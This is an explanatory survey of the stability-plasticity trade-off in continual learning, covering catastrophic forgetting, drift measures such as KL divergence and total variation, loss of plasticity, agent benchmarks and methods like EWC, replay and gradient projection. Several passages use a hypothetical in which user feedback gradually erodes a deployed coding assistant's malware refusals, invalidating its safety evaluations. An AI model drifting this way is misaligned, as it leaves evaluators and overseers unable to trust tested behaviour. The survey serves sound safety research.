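# The stability-plasticity trade-off in continual learning and bounds on updates to deployed agents

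## Learning after release: the problem and the basic terms

Continual learning is the branch of machine learning that studies systems which keep learning as new data arrives, instead of learning once and then staying fixed. Such a system needs stability, which means keeping the performance or behaviour it has already acquired while it learns new things. It also needs plasticity, the ability to change its behaviour in response to new experience. These two needs conflict, and the conflict is called the stability-plasticity trade-off. Systems that people already use present a further difficulty, because testing before release covered one particular version and every later change can move the system away from that version.

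### Frozen models and models that update in use

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them repeatedly. Each time, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. The weights store what the network has learned, so a snapshot of the current weights captures the model's knowledge, as *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, points out.

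*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the common practice as updating a model's weights in a separate phase, then deploying it with fixed parameters. A model deployed this way is frozen. Its developer may release a successor, but trains and tests the successor away from users before swapping it in.

*When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) uses a coding assistant to illustrate the difference between frozen and updating systems. In the frozen case, the developer trains the assistant on code up to a cut-off date, freezes the weights, evaluates the result and releases it. Programmers then work with the same weights for months. In the updating case, the developer trains, evaluates and releases the assistant as before, but the weights then change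 each time a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion. The assistant in month six differs from the assistant in month one, and both may differ from the one that the evaluators examined.

Users would want the second kind because an assistant frozen in January knows nothing about a code library published in March, and it will repeat a mistake in a team's codebase however often the team corrects it. The Gradient Flow newsletter article *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* says that a deployed system may accumulate logs and documents for 500 days without improving. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) similarly criticize the usual offline training of language models for leaving the experience gathered in deployment unused. Developers can retrain a model on all the old data plus the new, but that is slow and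 expensive.

The opposite worry is that updates could invalidate what the tests established. Suppose the coding assistant refused to write malware when evaluators asked for it. After release, some users push back on refusals, many of them security professionals with a legitimate need. If updates favour whatever satisfies users, the assistant will gradually refuse less, even without an attacker. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative presents this as a scenario, not a measurement, but it is plausible because the updates change the weights that produce the refusals. Deliberate abuse can produce the same result more simply. The accumulated difference in behaviour between the current version and the tested one is called drift.

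Products that appear to learn a user's name or preferences usually save a note in a separate database and read it back later, leaving the weights unchanged. This makes mistakes easier to repair, because an operator can delete a bad note, but there is no reliable way to remove a single bad lesson from a set of weights. A saved note can still change what the system does next, so the term "online update" covers any change to a system's weights or stored memory made from experience gathered while the system is in use.

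### Why new learning overwrites old

A network with two weights can show how learning a new example disrupts an old one. Suppose the network outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are its inputs, and has learned to output 2 when both inputs are 1, using w₁ = w₂ = 1. A new example requires an output of 0 when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, but the network currently outputs 1. Training on this example lowers w₁ to 0, which corrects the new output but changes the old one from 2 to 1, because both depend on w₁.

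That loss was avoidable. The weights w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2 get both examples right, and training that alternated between the examples would approach those values, but training on the new example alone never changes w₂. In a linear network like this one, the damage to the old answer is proportional to the overlap between the two inputs (their dot product), so there is no damage when the inputs don't overlap.

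In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how badly a neural network can forget what it has learned when it is trained on something new. They trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that contain a one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it had learned them all. Then they trained it on the 17 sums that contain a two and kept testing it on the first set. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos. After five more trials it was 1%, and by trial 15 the network answered none of them correctly.

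This sharp loss of earlier abilities, caused by training on new data, is called catastrophic forgetting. Researchers who worked with such networks all expected some interference, but its speed surprised them. Barnes and Underwood had earlier taught human volunteers to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then to pair the same syllables with new adjectives. The volunteers forgot the first list fairly gradually. When McCloskey and Cohen trained a network on a version of that task, however, it again forgot catastrophically. This happened because of the order of training rather than a lack of capacity, since a network trained on both lists mixed together learned both.

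The scoring made the collapse look somewhat more complete than it was. An answer counted as forgotten unless every output unit came within 0.5 of its original target, so a near miss scored the same as a blank. Hetherington and Seidenberg later measured how long a network took to relearn the old material and found that it was often very quick, which means that some trace had survived. French adds that later work found cases of more thorough forgetting. The 1989 arithmetic network is very simple by present standards, but Transformer reports that the problem persists in large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots.

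According to French, the shared weights that cause a network to forget also let it generalise, because what it learns from one example carries over to similar ones. A lookup table stores each answer in its own slot, so adding an entry leaves the others intact, but the table has no answer for a question that isn't stored in it. A designer therefore cannot simply remove the sharing to prevent forgetting.

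### The stability-plasticity dilemma

The problem had a name before McCloskey and Cohen ran their experiment. In *Adaptive resonance theory* (Grossberg, 2013), Stephen Grossberg, who builds mathematical models of the brain, traces his use of the term "stability-plasticity dilemma" to a 1980 paper. He was asking how brains learn quickly without wiping out what they already know.

*Some Psychophysiological and Pharmacological Correlates of a Developmental, Cognitive, and Motivational Theory* (Grossberg, 1984) contains an early statement of the stability-plasticity dilemma. Grossberg argues that a system should resist fluctuations in its surroundings that don't affect its success, but change rapidly when the surroundings make demands that do. He asks for "stability without rigidity" and "adaptability without chaos". One of his examples is reaching for a seen object. An adult's hand-eye coordination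 seems settled for life, but it adapts quickly when an experimenter puts inverting prisms in front of the eyes.

On this account, the hard part is distinguishing signals an agent should learn from and signals it should ignore. A coding assistant should not change because a programmer in a bad mood rejected a good suggestion, but it should adapt when a team rejects a suggestion because it has permanently dropped a library. The two rejections look identical when they happen. Grossberg's adaptive resonance theory addresses this problem by tying learning to how well an input matches a stored category.

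Grossberg thinks the value of retention depends on what is being learned. He calls catastrophic forgetting a good property for learning motor commands, because the commands that suited an infant's arm would be useless in an adult's. Something outside the learning rule has to determine which old abilities deserve protection.

Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) write in *CLaaS* that deployed language-model agents must adapt to changing environments and ideally keep their earlier capabilities as they do. After long training, a network can also suffer loss of plasticity, which means it becomes less and less able to learn new things. This is a separate fault from forgetting old ones. Meinert and colleagues observe that an agent can look perfectly stable just by ceasing to update.

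### Learning by acting

Much of the theory about limiting updates comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system, called the agent, learns from the results of its actions. At each moment the agent is in a state, which for the coding assistant is the code on the screen plus the programmer's request. The agent takes an action, here a suggestion. It then receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result, such as 1 if the programmer accepts the suggestion and 0 if the programmer rejects it.

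The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a probability for each action in each state. Learning means changing the policy so that the agent collects more reward over time. Later rewards matter because a suggestion may please the programmer now and break the program an hour later. The return is the total reward from some moment onwards, normally with later rewards counting for less. It equals r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Suppose the assistant receives a reward of 1 for an accepted suggestion, then 0, and then −2 when the bug is discovered. With γ = 0.9, the return is 1 + 0 − 1.62 = −0.62, so the suggestion was bad despite its immediate reward.

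The value of a state is the average return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. Value therefore depends on both the state and the policy, so a change in the agent's later behavior can change the value of its current state.

Data is stationary when the probability distribution that generates it stays the same over time. The coding assistant's data would be stationary if programmers kept sending the same mix of requests and judged the suggestions by the same standards. Real data is mostly nonstationary, meaning that its distribution changes, as when the March library comes out or a team adopts new conventions. Meinert and colleagues explain that experimenters commonly simplify this by presenting a finite series of tasks, each stationary in itself, and often telling the agent where one task ends and the next begins. A deployed assistant isn't told when its data changes.

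The agent also causes some of the change itself. Its policy determines which states and outcomes it encounters, and so what it can learn from. If the coding assistant stops proposing a certain library, programmers can no longer accept or reject that proposal. If avoiding the library was a mistake, the assistant no longer receives the feedback that might have corrected it. A change in the data caused by the learner's own actions or predictions is called a self-induced shift.

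### How far a policy has moved

Limiting change requires measuring it. How far the weights have moved is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026), a mathematical analysis of simple networks, shows that many different configurations of weights compute the same function, so large changes in weights may not affect behaviour. Conversely, French describes "weight cliffs", where a tiny change in weights ruins earlier learning. It is safer to compare what two versions of an agent would do in the same state.

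Take a state in which the coding assistant chooses between two ways of writing a loop. The old policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after an update the new policy gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½(|0.6 − 0.5| + |0.4 − 0.5|) = 0.1

It has a plain meaning. No action, or set of actions, has become more than 0.1 more likely or less likely than before.

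Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL, works with ratios. For each action, take the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities as weights:

KL(new‖old) = 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

KL(new‖old) measures how quickly an observer watching the new policy's choices would gather evidence that they came from the new policy rather than the old one. At 0.020 per choice, the observer would need about 150 choices, on average, for the evidence to reach odds of 20 to 1. The order of the two policies matters, and KL(old‖new) is very slightly higher here.

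Total variation and KL divergence can differ greatly when rare actions change. If the new policy gives a probability of 0.01 to an action that had zero probability under the old policy, total variation from that change is only 0.01, while KL(new‖old) is infinite. This difference matters to a tester who cares about one forbidden action. Both measures also describe a single state, so anyone setting a limit for a whole policy must specify whether it applies to every state or to an average across states. An average can hide a large change in a state that the agent seldom visits.

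Small changes also add up. If the assistant repeats the same shift three more times, to 0.7, 0.8 and then 0.9, each step has a total variation of 0.1 and a KL below 0.04 from the version before it. But the final version has a total variation of 0.4 and a KL of about 0.37 from the tested version, and that KL is more than three times the sum of the KLs for the four separate steps. A rule that capped each update at a KL of 0.04 would have allowed all four.

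That rule is a step limit, which restricts how far one update may move the system from its latest version. An anchored limit restricts how far the system may ever move from one fixed reference, such as the version the evaluators tested. An anchored limit of 0.1 on KL would have allowed the second update, at 0.08, and blocked the third, at 0.19. Methods for protecting old knowledge and for gating updates often limit other quantities instead. Anyone who releases a system that keeps learning needs to know which of these methods, if any, limit what the system can become.

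## What stability and plasticity mean, and how each is measured

Most measures of stability and plasticity come from a table of test scores. An experimenter trains a learner on several tasks in order and, after each one, tests it on every task it has trained on so far. The table has a row for each round of testing and a column for each task. Two more general definitions use information theory and don't require the data to be divided into tasks, which matters for a deployed assistant that isn't told when its data changes.

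### Scores from a table of tasks

Suppose learner A produces these accuracies on three tasks:

| Tested after | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.95 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 0.80 | 0.93 | – |
| Task 3 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The bottom row averages 0.783. That figure alone doesn't show whether A learned the tasks badly or learned them well and then lost them. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, therefore add a forgetting score. If a(k, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on tasks 1 to k, then

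forgetting of task j = (highest a(l, j) at any earlier stage l) − a(k, j)

A has lost 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 on task 1 and 0.93 − 0.85 = 0.08 on task 2, an average of 0.215. The average excludes task 3 because A has had no chance to forget it.

Learner B reaches only 0.70, 0.68 and 0.66 on the same tasks, but it keeps those scores to the end, so its forgetting is zero. Judged by forgetting alone, B would rank above A, even though its final average is 0.68, about ten points below A's.

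Plasticity can be measured from the table's diagonal. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) reports average learning accuracy, the mean of each task's score right after the learner has trained on it. A gets 0.927 and B gets 0.68. With three tasks, if each task's best score comes right after training, the final average equals the learning accuracy minus two thirds of the average forgetting. For A that is 0.927 − 0.143 = 0.783. Forgetting lowered A's final average by 0.143, which is less than the 0.247 B fell behind A by learning less.

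The diagonal can understate plasticity if later tasks are harder. Chaudhry and colleagues therefore train a reference model on all the data so far and subtract the learner's accuracy on the newest task from the reference model's. They call the difference intransigence. If the reference model scored 0.94 on task 3, A's intransigence would be 0.04 and B's 0.28. Each comparison requires a full retraining, which continual learning is supposed to avoid.

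Lopez-Paz and Ranzato use two other scores in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on an earlier task, measured as the final accuracy minus the accuracy right after training on that task. Forward transfer is the effect of learning on tasks that the learner hasn't trained on yet. A's average backward transfer is −0.215, the negative of its forgetting, but the two scores don't always match in size. Chaudhry and colleagues give an example in which accuracy on the first task goes from 0.7 to 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 as the learner trains on later tasks. Backward transfer is −0.2, but their forgetting score is 0.3 because it is measured from the peak of 0.8, reached after the second task.

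The two scores differ because they use different reference points, and neither uses the one that an owner of a deployed system needs. If evaluators tested A after task 2 and approved it, the relevant loss on task 1 is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20, regardless of A's earlier accuracy. An owner can calculate this loss by subtracting later rows of the table from the tested version's row. Even then, two versions with equal accuracy can behave differently. If each scores 80% but they make their mistakes on different inputs, they can disagree on 40% of inputs while the table shows no forgetting.

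Measurements of what a network has kept also depend on what it is told during the test. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a network that learns handwritten digits in five pairs, from 0 and 1 up to 8 and 9. If the tester reveals which pair an image belongs to, the network only has to choose between two digits. Without that hint, it must choose among all ten, which is much harder and closer to what a deployed system faces.

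### Forgetting and implasticity in a limited memory

*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with limited memory and an endless stream of data. The agent's state U includes everything it retains, such as weights, notes and stored examples. When an observation O arrives, the agent computes a new state. Because U has limited capacity, the agent's predictions are worse than those of an ideal predictor with access to the whole history. The agent's error is the KL divergence between the ideal prediction and the best prediction that U allows.

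To split this error they use mutual information. I(X; Y) is the average amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, and I(X; Y | Z) is the reduction left over for someone who already knows Z. If F stands for all future data, the long-run error is

I(F; U_old | U_new, O) + I(F; O | U_new)

The first term is forgetting, which is information about the future that was in the old state but is in neither the new state nor the latest observation. The second term is implasticity, which is information about the future that was in the latest observation but is not in the new state. This simple form holds only when inputs don't depend on the past and the statistics of the process don't change over time. The general version adds up the same two kinds of loss over every earlier step.

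One example is an agent that tracks a slowly wandering quantity from noisy readings. It stores one number and, after each reading Y, moves that number a fraction α of the way towards Y. If it stores the number with unlimited precision, it forgets nothing, because anyone who knows Y and the new number can work out the old one. With limited precision, it can forget. Suppose the agent can store only whole numbers, α is 0.4 and the reading is 15. Old values of 8 and 9 become 10.8 and 11.4, which both round to 11, so the new number no longer shows which of the two was stored before.

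A larger α brings old values closer together, so more of them merge. Kumar and colleagues find that increasing α raises forgetting and lowers implasticity over most of its range. The best α is smaller when the tracked quantity changes more slowly, because old readings stay useful for longer.

Both terms concern future performance, whereas the scores in a task table measure performance on past tasks. If a coding assistant forgets a library nobody will use again, it incurs no forgetting error here, although its score on a test of that library would collapse. This seems right for measuring usefulness but less suitable for safety, because a refusal that matters once in a million requests adds almost nothing to an average error.

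In the same framework, an agent that stops updating misses useful information if its environment is nonstationary. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) defines an environment as nonstationary for an agent if new observations keep carrying useful information that the agent's state lacks. Once the agent freezes, its state no longer changes, so all of that information counts as implasticity. An environment with fixed rules can still be nonstationary in this sense for an agent too small to store what it has seen.

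The 2023 analysis has two gaps. It assumes that the agent makes the best possible prediction from whatever it retains, so it leaves out anything that goes wrong in training. It also covers only prediction, where the agent's outputs don't change what it observes next.

### Plasticity as influence

Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, put actions at the centre. They define plasticity as the amount of information that flows from an agent's observations to its actions. For steps 1 to n, with each observation arriving before the action of the same step, the flow is

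I(O → A) = Σᵢ I(O₁…Oᵢ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁)

Directed information from observations to actions is the amount that the observations so far help to predict each action, beyond what the agent's earlier actions already reveal, summed over all the actions. Abel and colleagues generalise it so that the observations can come from one stretch of time and the actions from another. They define an agent's plasticity as the largest value of this generalised measure across a chosen set of environments.

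Suppose the coding assistant gets a new file at each step, and the file is equally likely to use tabs or spaces. If the assistant always copies the file's style, its plasticity is 1 bit per action. If it copies the style 90% of the time, its plasticity drops to about 0.53 bits, and if it always uses tabs, its plasticity is zero.

An assistant with frozen weights can also copy a file's style, so it too scores 1 bit. The definition therefore counts ordinary reactions as well as learning. Abel and colleagues point out that one could measure the flow into the agent's choice of policy or its internal state instead of its actions, which would be closer to what continual learning researchers usually mean by plasticity. Oddly, the definition also gives every agent zero plasticity in an environment with no randomness, because the agent's observations could not have been different.

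Empowerment measures the reverse flow, which is how much an agent's actions influence its later observations. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, because each receives the signals the other sends. The assistant's environment consists largely of its users, so making the assistant more responsive to them gives them more power over it, including any user who wants it to write malware.

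They also prove that

empowerment + plasticity ≤ m

where the ceiling m depends on the lengths of the two stretches of time and on how many different actions and observations are possible. The two flows add up to the total information that the actions and observations share, and that total has a limit. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a switch. At one end the light changes at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse can learn from it but not control it. At the other end the switch always works, so the mouse has full control and the light tells it nothing new.

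An agent at the ceiling can gain influence over its surroundings only by becoming less open to them. The result constrains an agent far below the ceiling much less, since that agent may be able to increase both its influence and its openness. It also applies only to a single pair of time windows, so an agent can absorb information in one period and exert control in another.

Lucas and Precup (2026) tried maximising plasticity directly in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*. In a tiny environment with two states and two actions, their agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. In a larger environment, the agent could enter either a room where every move led somewhere random or a room where it could steer freely, and it went to the random room. Responding to noise raises this kind of plasticity. Kumar and colleagues' implasticity does not increase when an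 agent ignores noise, because noise carries no information about the future.

Researchers disagree about where stability fits. Lucas and Precup treat empowerment as the other side of the trade-off from plasticity. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *Ergodic Risk Measures*, treat the dilemma as choosing the right amount of plasticity, and Abel and colleagues leave a definition of stability for later work. None of these approaches yet limits how far a policy can drift. Even if only one bit of information could flow from experience to policy, a user's feedback could still switch the assistant between two policies as different as refusing every malware request and granting every one.

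### Losing the ability to learn

Forgetting was well known by 1989. Loss of plasticity took longer to attract attention, although psychologists reported it in neural networks around 2000. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated it on a large scale. The study paired 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, to create up to half a million small tasks, such as telling cats from houses. A network trained on one pair, was tested on new images of that pair, and then moved on to the next. The tasks don't get harder on average and the network is never retested on old ones, so a falling score means that it is getting worse at learning.

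Networks scored up to 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they scored close to or below a simple linear network at every learning rate tested. A second experiment used CIFAR-100, another image collection, and added classes five at a time up to 100. The network kept training on the old classes, so forgetting did not affect the comparison. At first it did better than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes and finished 5% lower.

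The third experiment used reinforcement learning. A simulated four-legged "ant" learned to walk with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm. The friction of the floor changed every 2 million steps, and performance got worse with successive changes. When the researchers kept the friction constant, PPO improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the ant failed in every episode. This result is harder to interpret than the image results because a worse policy also collects worse data. But most of the network's units had gone dormant, as in the image experiments, which suggests that the network itself had deteriorated.

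Two remedies worked fairly well. The first, L2 regularization, is a penalty that pulls every weight towards zero, whereas penalties against forgetting pull weights towards their old values. In the ant experiments, L2 regularization made the weights so small that it kept the agent from settling on a good way of walking. The second remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a tiny share of the least-used units to new random values at each step. It did best overall, though in the ant experiments it was combined with a little L2 regularization. Several standard training techniques, including the Adam optimizer, made the loss of plasticity worse.

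Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, turn the choice of what to reset into a calculation. They measure stability by the squared distance between the old weights and the new ones. Their plasticity measure is how far each layer is from treating all directions alike, since a layer that magnifies some signals and flattens others is harder to train. For a layer with weight matrix W and its replacement V, FIRE solves

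minimise ‖W − V‖² subject to VᵀV = I

If a layer multiplies signals by 3 in one direction and by 0.2 in another, FIRE sets both factors to 1. The new matrix is at a squared distance of 2² + 0.8² = 4.64 from the original, and no other matrix with both factors equal to 1 is closer.

FIRE beat or roughly matched other kinds of reset in most tests on images, a small language model, Atari games and simulated humanoid robots, and it added less than 1% to training time. One rival, DASH, did better on CIFAR-100. FIRE measures stability by the distance between weights, which is a poor guide to behaviour. Han and colleagues do prove that this distance caps the change in one summary of the network's internal features, but the cap gets looser as the layers' weights grow. FIRE also moves the weights as far as the condition requires, with no limit, and starts again from the current weights at each reset.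 The experiments assume that the learner still has its old data, so they don't show how much the learner would remember without that data.

Common warning signs of lost plasticity are unreliable. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) defines plasticity as the share of the loss, the training error, that a fixed number of training steps would remove on a given task. Reducing the loss from 0.2 to 0.1 counts as 0.5, and reducing it from 2.0 to 1.5 counts as 0.25. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues then construct a network whose features look almost ideally varied, which people usually take as a sign of health. The features fail to distinguish only two inputs, but the new task requires different outputs for those two. Training this network makes no progress on the task, while a wide enough network with random weights would very probably remove nearly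 all the error in one step.

One proposed measure of plasticity is a score based on how strong and how consistent the training signal is on the new task. Given two saved networks, the score correctly predicted which would learn faster 98.7% of the time on a simple regression problem, compared with 76.5% for the best alternative. On scrambled handwritten digits, the figures were 90.6% and 85.8%. Predictions based on the share of active units were right only 34.6% of the time on the digits, which is worse than chance. The tests used small networks in supervised learning. The score also needs labelled examples from the new task, so an owner can't use it to certify plasticity for tasks nobody has seen.

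### One dial or two failures

In the traditional picture, a single dial sets how much the learner keeps of what it already knows, and keeping more means learning less. The tracking agent's α is a dial of this kind, and Chaudhry and colleagues say that forgetting and intransigence usually do move in opposite directions.

Dohare and colleagues' results don't fit well with the idea of a trade-off between stability and plasticity. Their ImageNet networks got worse at learning even though they had no protection for old tasks, so they weren't giving up plasticity in exchange for retention. FIRE also outperformed the rival resets on both its stability and plasticity measures, which should be impossible if every gain in one required a loss in the other.

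One defense of treating stability and plasticity as a single dial is that the trade-off applies only to a learner that already makes full use of its capacity. Similarly, Chaudhry and colleagues argue that a strong negative correlation between forgetting and difficulty learning new tasks suggests that the model is full or that the method wastes capacity. Kumar and colleagues assume that the agent uses its state ideally, so their analysis excludes the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues describe.

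This answer seems right, but accepting it means accepting most of the opposing view. A network full of dormant units has unused capacity, and repairing it need not erase any old knowledge. A network with no spare capacity has to lose some old knowledge to learn something new. In practice an owner rarely knows which case applies, so a good retention score isn't evidence that a system can still learn. The repair is also an update. Resetting units or reshaping layers produces a version that the evaluators haven't seen, and a rare refusal might depend on a seldom-used unit.

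### How language-model agents score

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, June 2026) tests whether language-model agents improve with experience. It covers six fields, including software engineering, sales forecasting and poker. In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names and earns more reward for using fewer queries. Halfway through, a migration renames the tables, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

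A strong model may do well without learning anything, so each system is run twice, once with its accumulated experience and once starting fresh on every question. The gain is the difference between the two average scores, divided by the difference between the maximum score and the fresh average. If a system averages 0.40 fresh and 0.55 with experience, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15/0.60 = 25%.

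The best result was a 25.4% gain, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 achieved when it kept the whole record of its earlier work in its input. The coding agent Claude Code, using the same model, gained 23.9%, a difference within the margin of error. Sonnet gained 18.2% when it had to keep its own notes. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% with GPT-5.4 and cost the most to run. The researchers conclude that plain records beat dedicated memory systems, but in their tests with GPT-5.4, the memory system Mem0 gained 20.2% and the plain record 20.1%.

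Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into stability and plasticity. Stability is the gain on the first question after a change such as the migration, when the agent can rely only on what it learned before. Plasticity is the gain on later questions, once feedback starts to arrive. Sonnet with notes was the most stable system but adapted less well. The plain record with Sonnet and Claude Code showed the most plasticity. ACE and the plain record with GPT-5.4 had almost no stability, so nearly all their gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. A common failure was rigidity, in which agents kept early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

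"Stability" has a narrower meaning here than in a task table: it measures whether old lessons help in new conditions, which is closer to forward transfer than to retaining an old skill. An agent could score well on it and still fail if the original database came back. The models date from December 2025 to April 2026, and newer ones have since replaced them. All the systems learned by storing text, with their weights frozen, so the results don't show how agents that update their weights would score.

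## Methods that protect old knowledge, and what each holds fixed

A system that updates its weights, unlike an agent that only saves text, needs a way to protect what the weights already store. Researchers have tried penalizing changes to important weights, retraining on stored data, removing the part of each update that would damage old knowledge, and confining new learning to new parameters. Each method holds something different fixed, and most don't hold the system's behaviour fixed.

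### Charging for changes to important weights

The best-known penalty method is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016). Since many weight settings work equally well in a large network, one that suits a new task B probably lies near the old solution for task A. EWC looks for it by minimising

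L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, θ* is the network's weights after learning task A, and λ sets how much A matters compared with B. Fᵢ is the Fisher information of weight i, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities on task A respond to a small change in that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for weights with larger Fᵢ.

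Take two weights. Task A's loss is ½(10w₁² + 0.1w₂²), so its optimum is (0, 0) and a change in w₁ costs a hundred times as much as the same change in w₂. Task B's loss is ½((w₁ − 1)² + (w₂ − 1)²), with its optimum at (1, 1). Plain retraining on B moves the weights to (1, 1) and raises A's loss from 0 to 5.05. With λ = 1 and A's curvatures of 10 and 0.1 as the Fᵢ, each weight stops where the two pulls balance:

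w₁ = 1/(1 + 10) ≈ 0.091 and w₂ = 1/(1 + 0.1) ≈ 0.909

Task A's loss is now only 0.083, but protecting A leaves task B with a loss of 0.417, when it could have been 0. A uniform penalty with the same average stiffness would stop both weights at 0.165 and do worse on both tasks, with losses of 0.138 on A and 0.697 on B.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits, shuffling the pixels differently for each task. Without protection the network forgot earlier tasks, and with a uniform penalty on weight changes it couldn't learn new ones properly. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) let it learn many tasks with only a modest rise in errors. They also trained agents on sets of ten Atari games, where human-level play on every game would score 10. Agents trained the ordinary way never scored above 1, while agents trained with EWC learned several games. The EWC agents also had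 a few parameters for each game, stored recent experience, and a module that inferred which game was on the screen.

The penalty discourages forgetting but sets no fixed limit on it. If B's loss were weighted 100 times as heavily, w₁ would move to 0.909 and A's loss would rise to 4.18 under the same penalty. Successful training can't leave the sum of B's loss and the penalty above its starting value, so the penalty can't exceed the improvement on B. This caps the rise in A's loss at 0.583 in the original example, but at almost 100 when B's loss is weighted a hundredfold. An owner who doesn't know the next task can therefore guarantee little in advance about how much A's loss will rise.

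For small changes, EWC's penalty approximates the KL divergence between the old and new policies on task A's inputs. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives this for language models. EWC therefore penalizes changes in behaviour, but the approximation gets worse as the weights move further. EWC also treats each weight separately. Suppose a network outputs w₁ + w₂ on an old input. Raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the output unchanged, yet EWC penalizes both changes. Raising both by that amount does twice the damage that the penalty accounts for. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the estimate by adding noise to a game-playing network only in directions that should have had no effect, and the network still played worse.

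Over many updates, the result depends heavily on which weights the penalty is anchored to. Suppose the next twenty tasks are all identical to B. If the penalty always pulls towards A's original weights, the result stays at (0.091, 0.909). If each round measures movement from the latest weights instead, w₁ covers another eleventh of the remaining distance each round. After twenty rounds it reaches 0.85, and A's loss is about 3.7. Kirkpatrick and colleagues avoid this drift by keeping a penalty for each earlier task, anchored at the weights the network had when that task ended. But they derived the formula for two tasks only, and *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that Huszár later questioned its use for longer sequences.

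### Rehearsing old data

In the two-weight example, EWC gives the same answer as training on both tasks together, because the penalty happens to equal A's loss. In a real network, the penalty only approximates that loss. Rehearsal, also called replay, uses the loss itself. The developer keeps some old examples and mixes them into the new training data. Kirkpatrick and colleagues considered this impractical for large numbers of tasks, because the set of stored examples has to grow with the number of tasks. But *MSSR* (2026) calls it particularly practical for large language models, where penalties would need reliable importance estimates for billions of weights.

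Rehearsal keeps the average loss on the stored examples low. It doesn't directly limit changes to skills that those examples don't cover, so a coding assistant may stop refusing malware requests if the stored examples include none.

Developers can also use a model to generate examples for old tasks. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers adapted Nemotron 3 Super, an open language model. They mixed in some of its original training data and answers that the unmodified model had generated for skills they wanted to preserve. *On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) has the current model answer prompts from past tasks after each round of training, and keeps the answers in which the model is most confident.

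Jupiter-N's examples come from a fixed version of the model, so they pull the model towards that version however many updates follow. On-Policy Replay instead takes its answers from the latest version. If that version has already drifted on some prompt, its new answer can enter the store and become the next training target. Filtering by confidence won't remove wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence.

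### Removing the harmful part of an update

Gradient projection changes the direction of an update so that it doesn't disturb old answers. The earlier network, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, lost its answer of 2 for the input (1, 1) when it learned to give 0 for (1, 0). Ordinary training lowered only w₁, in the direction (−1, 0). Projection removes the part of this direction along the old input, which leaves (−½, ½). w₂ then rises as fast as w₁ falls, so training moves the weights from (1, 1) to (0, 2), where both answers are right.

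The learner only has to store the direction of the old input. Saha, Garg and Roy's gradient projection memory (2021) stores sets of such directions for a deep network. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's gradient episodic memory is less strict. It keeps old examples and alters an update only if the update would increase the loss on them.

In the linear network, the answer to (1, 1) can't change however many updates follow, so projection acts as an anchored limit of zero for that input. In a deep network, the effect of one weight depends on the others, so each small step preserves old answers only approximately, and the errors can add up. Protection also reduces plasticity. A network with two weights has only two independent directions, so once it has protected (1, 1) and (1, 0), it can't learn anything more.

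### New parameters and slower ones

Developers can also freeze the original weights and train a small added part, called an adapter. In LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common method, the adapter is the product of two thin matrices, and the model adds this product to a frozen weight matrix. For a 1,000-by-1,000 weight matrix and an adapter of rank 8, developers train 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

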